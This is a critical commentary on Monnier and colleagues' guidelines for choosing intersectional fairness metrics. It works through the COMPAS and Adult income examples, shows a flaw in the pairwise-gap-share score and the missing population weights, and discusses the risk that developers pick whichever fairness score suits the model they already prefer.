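The first of two example datasets is COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants, with groups defined by sex and race. If the main concern is wrongful imprisonment, the base metric should be the false positive rate, and the aim is to prevent any subgroup from facing a much higher risk than the others. The suggested score is the share of pairwise gaps above a high limit.

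The share of pairwise gaps that exceed the limit is not a very good score for detecting a singled-out subgroup. Suppose there are six subgroups and one has a far higher false positive rate than the other five, which all have the same rate. Five of the 15 pairwise gaps exceed the limit, so the score is 33%. If three subgroups have the high rate and three have the low one, nine gaps exceed the limit and the score is 60%. The score therefore rates the case with one singled-out subgroup as less unfair. The largest gap from the average, which is also on the paper's list of scores for this pattern, would fit the aim better.

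The second case uses the Adult income data, with groups defined by sex, race and marital status. Because the concern is widespread inequality, Monnier and colleagues compare how often the model predicts a high income in each subgroup and suggest adding up all the pairwise gaps. The sum reflects small differences throughout the population, but it counts each pair of subgroups equally, so a gap between two subgroups of 20 people adds as much as the same gap between two subgroups of 5,000. If "widespread" means affecting many people, the sum needs population weights.

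The guidelines don't cover when to use such weights. They sort scores by the shape of the disparities and don't account for group sizes, so they don't help in choosing between the population-weighted and group-weighted means. Monnier and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They regard no pattern as worse in itself, describe the two cases as illustrations, and say a full justification would need experts in the field and social scientists.

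Guidelines like these are most useful to people who already know what they object to, because they can use them to check whether a formula matches their stated aim. They offer little protection against a developer who looks at the results first. In Monnier and colleagues' test of seven models, such a developer could justify choosing any of them by picking a suitable score and a pattern of concern to match. *When the technical is also normative* describes the same danger in health research, where analysts may present whichever index best supports their conclusion, and argues that stating the value judgements openly reduces it. Developers choosing a fairness score would have to state theirs before anyone compared the models.
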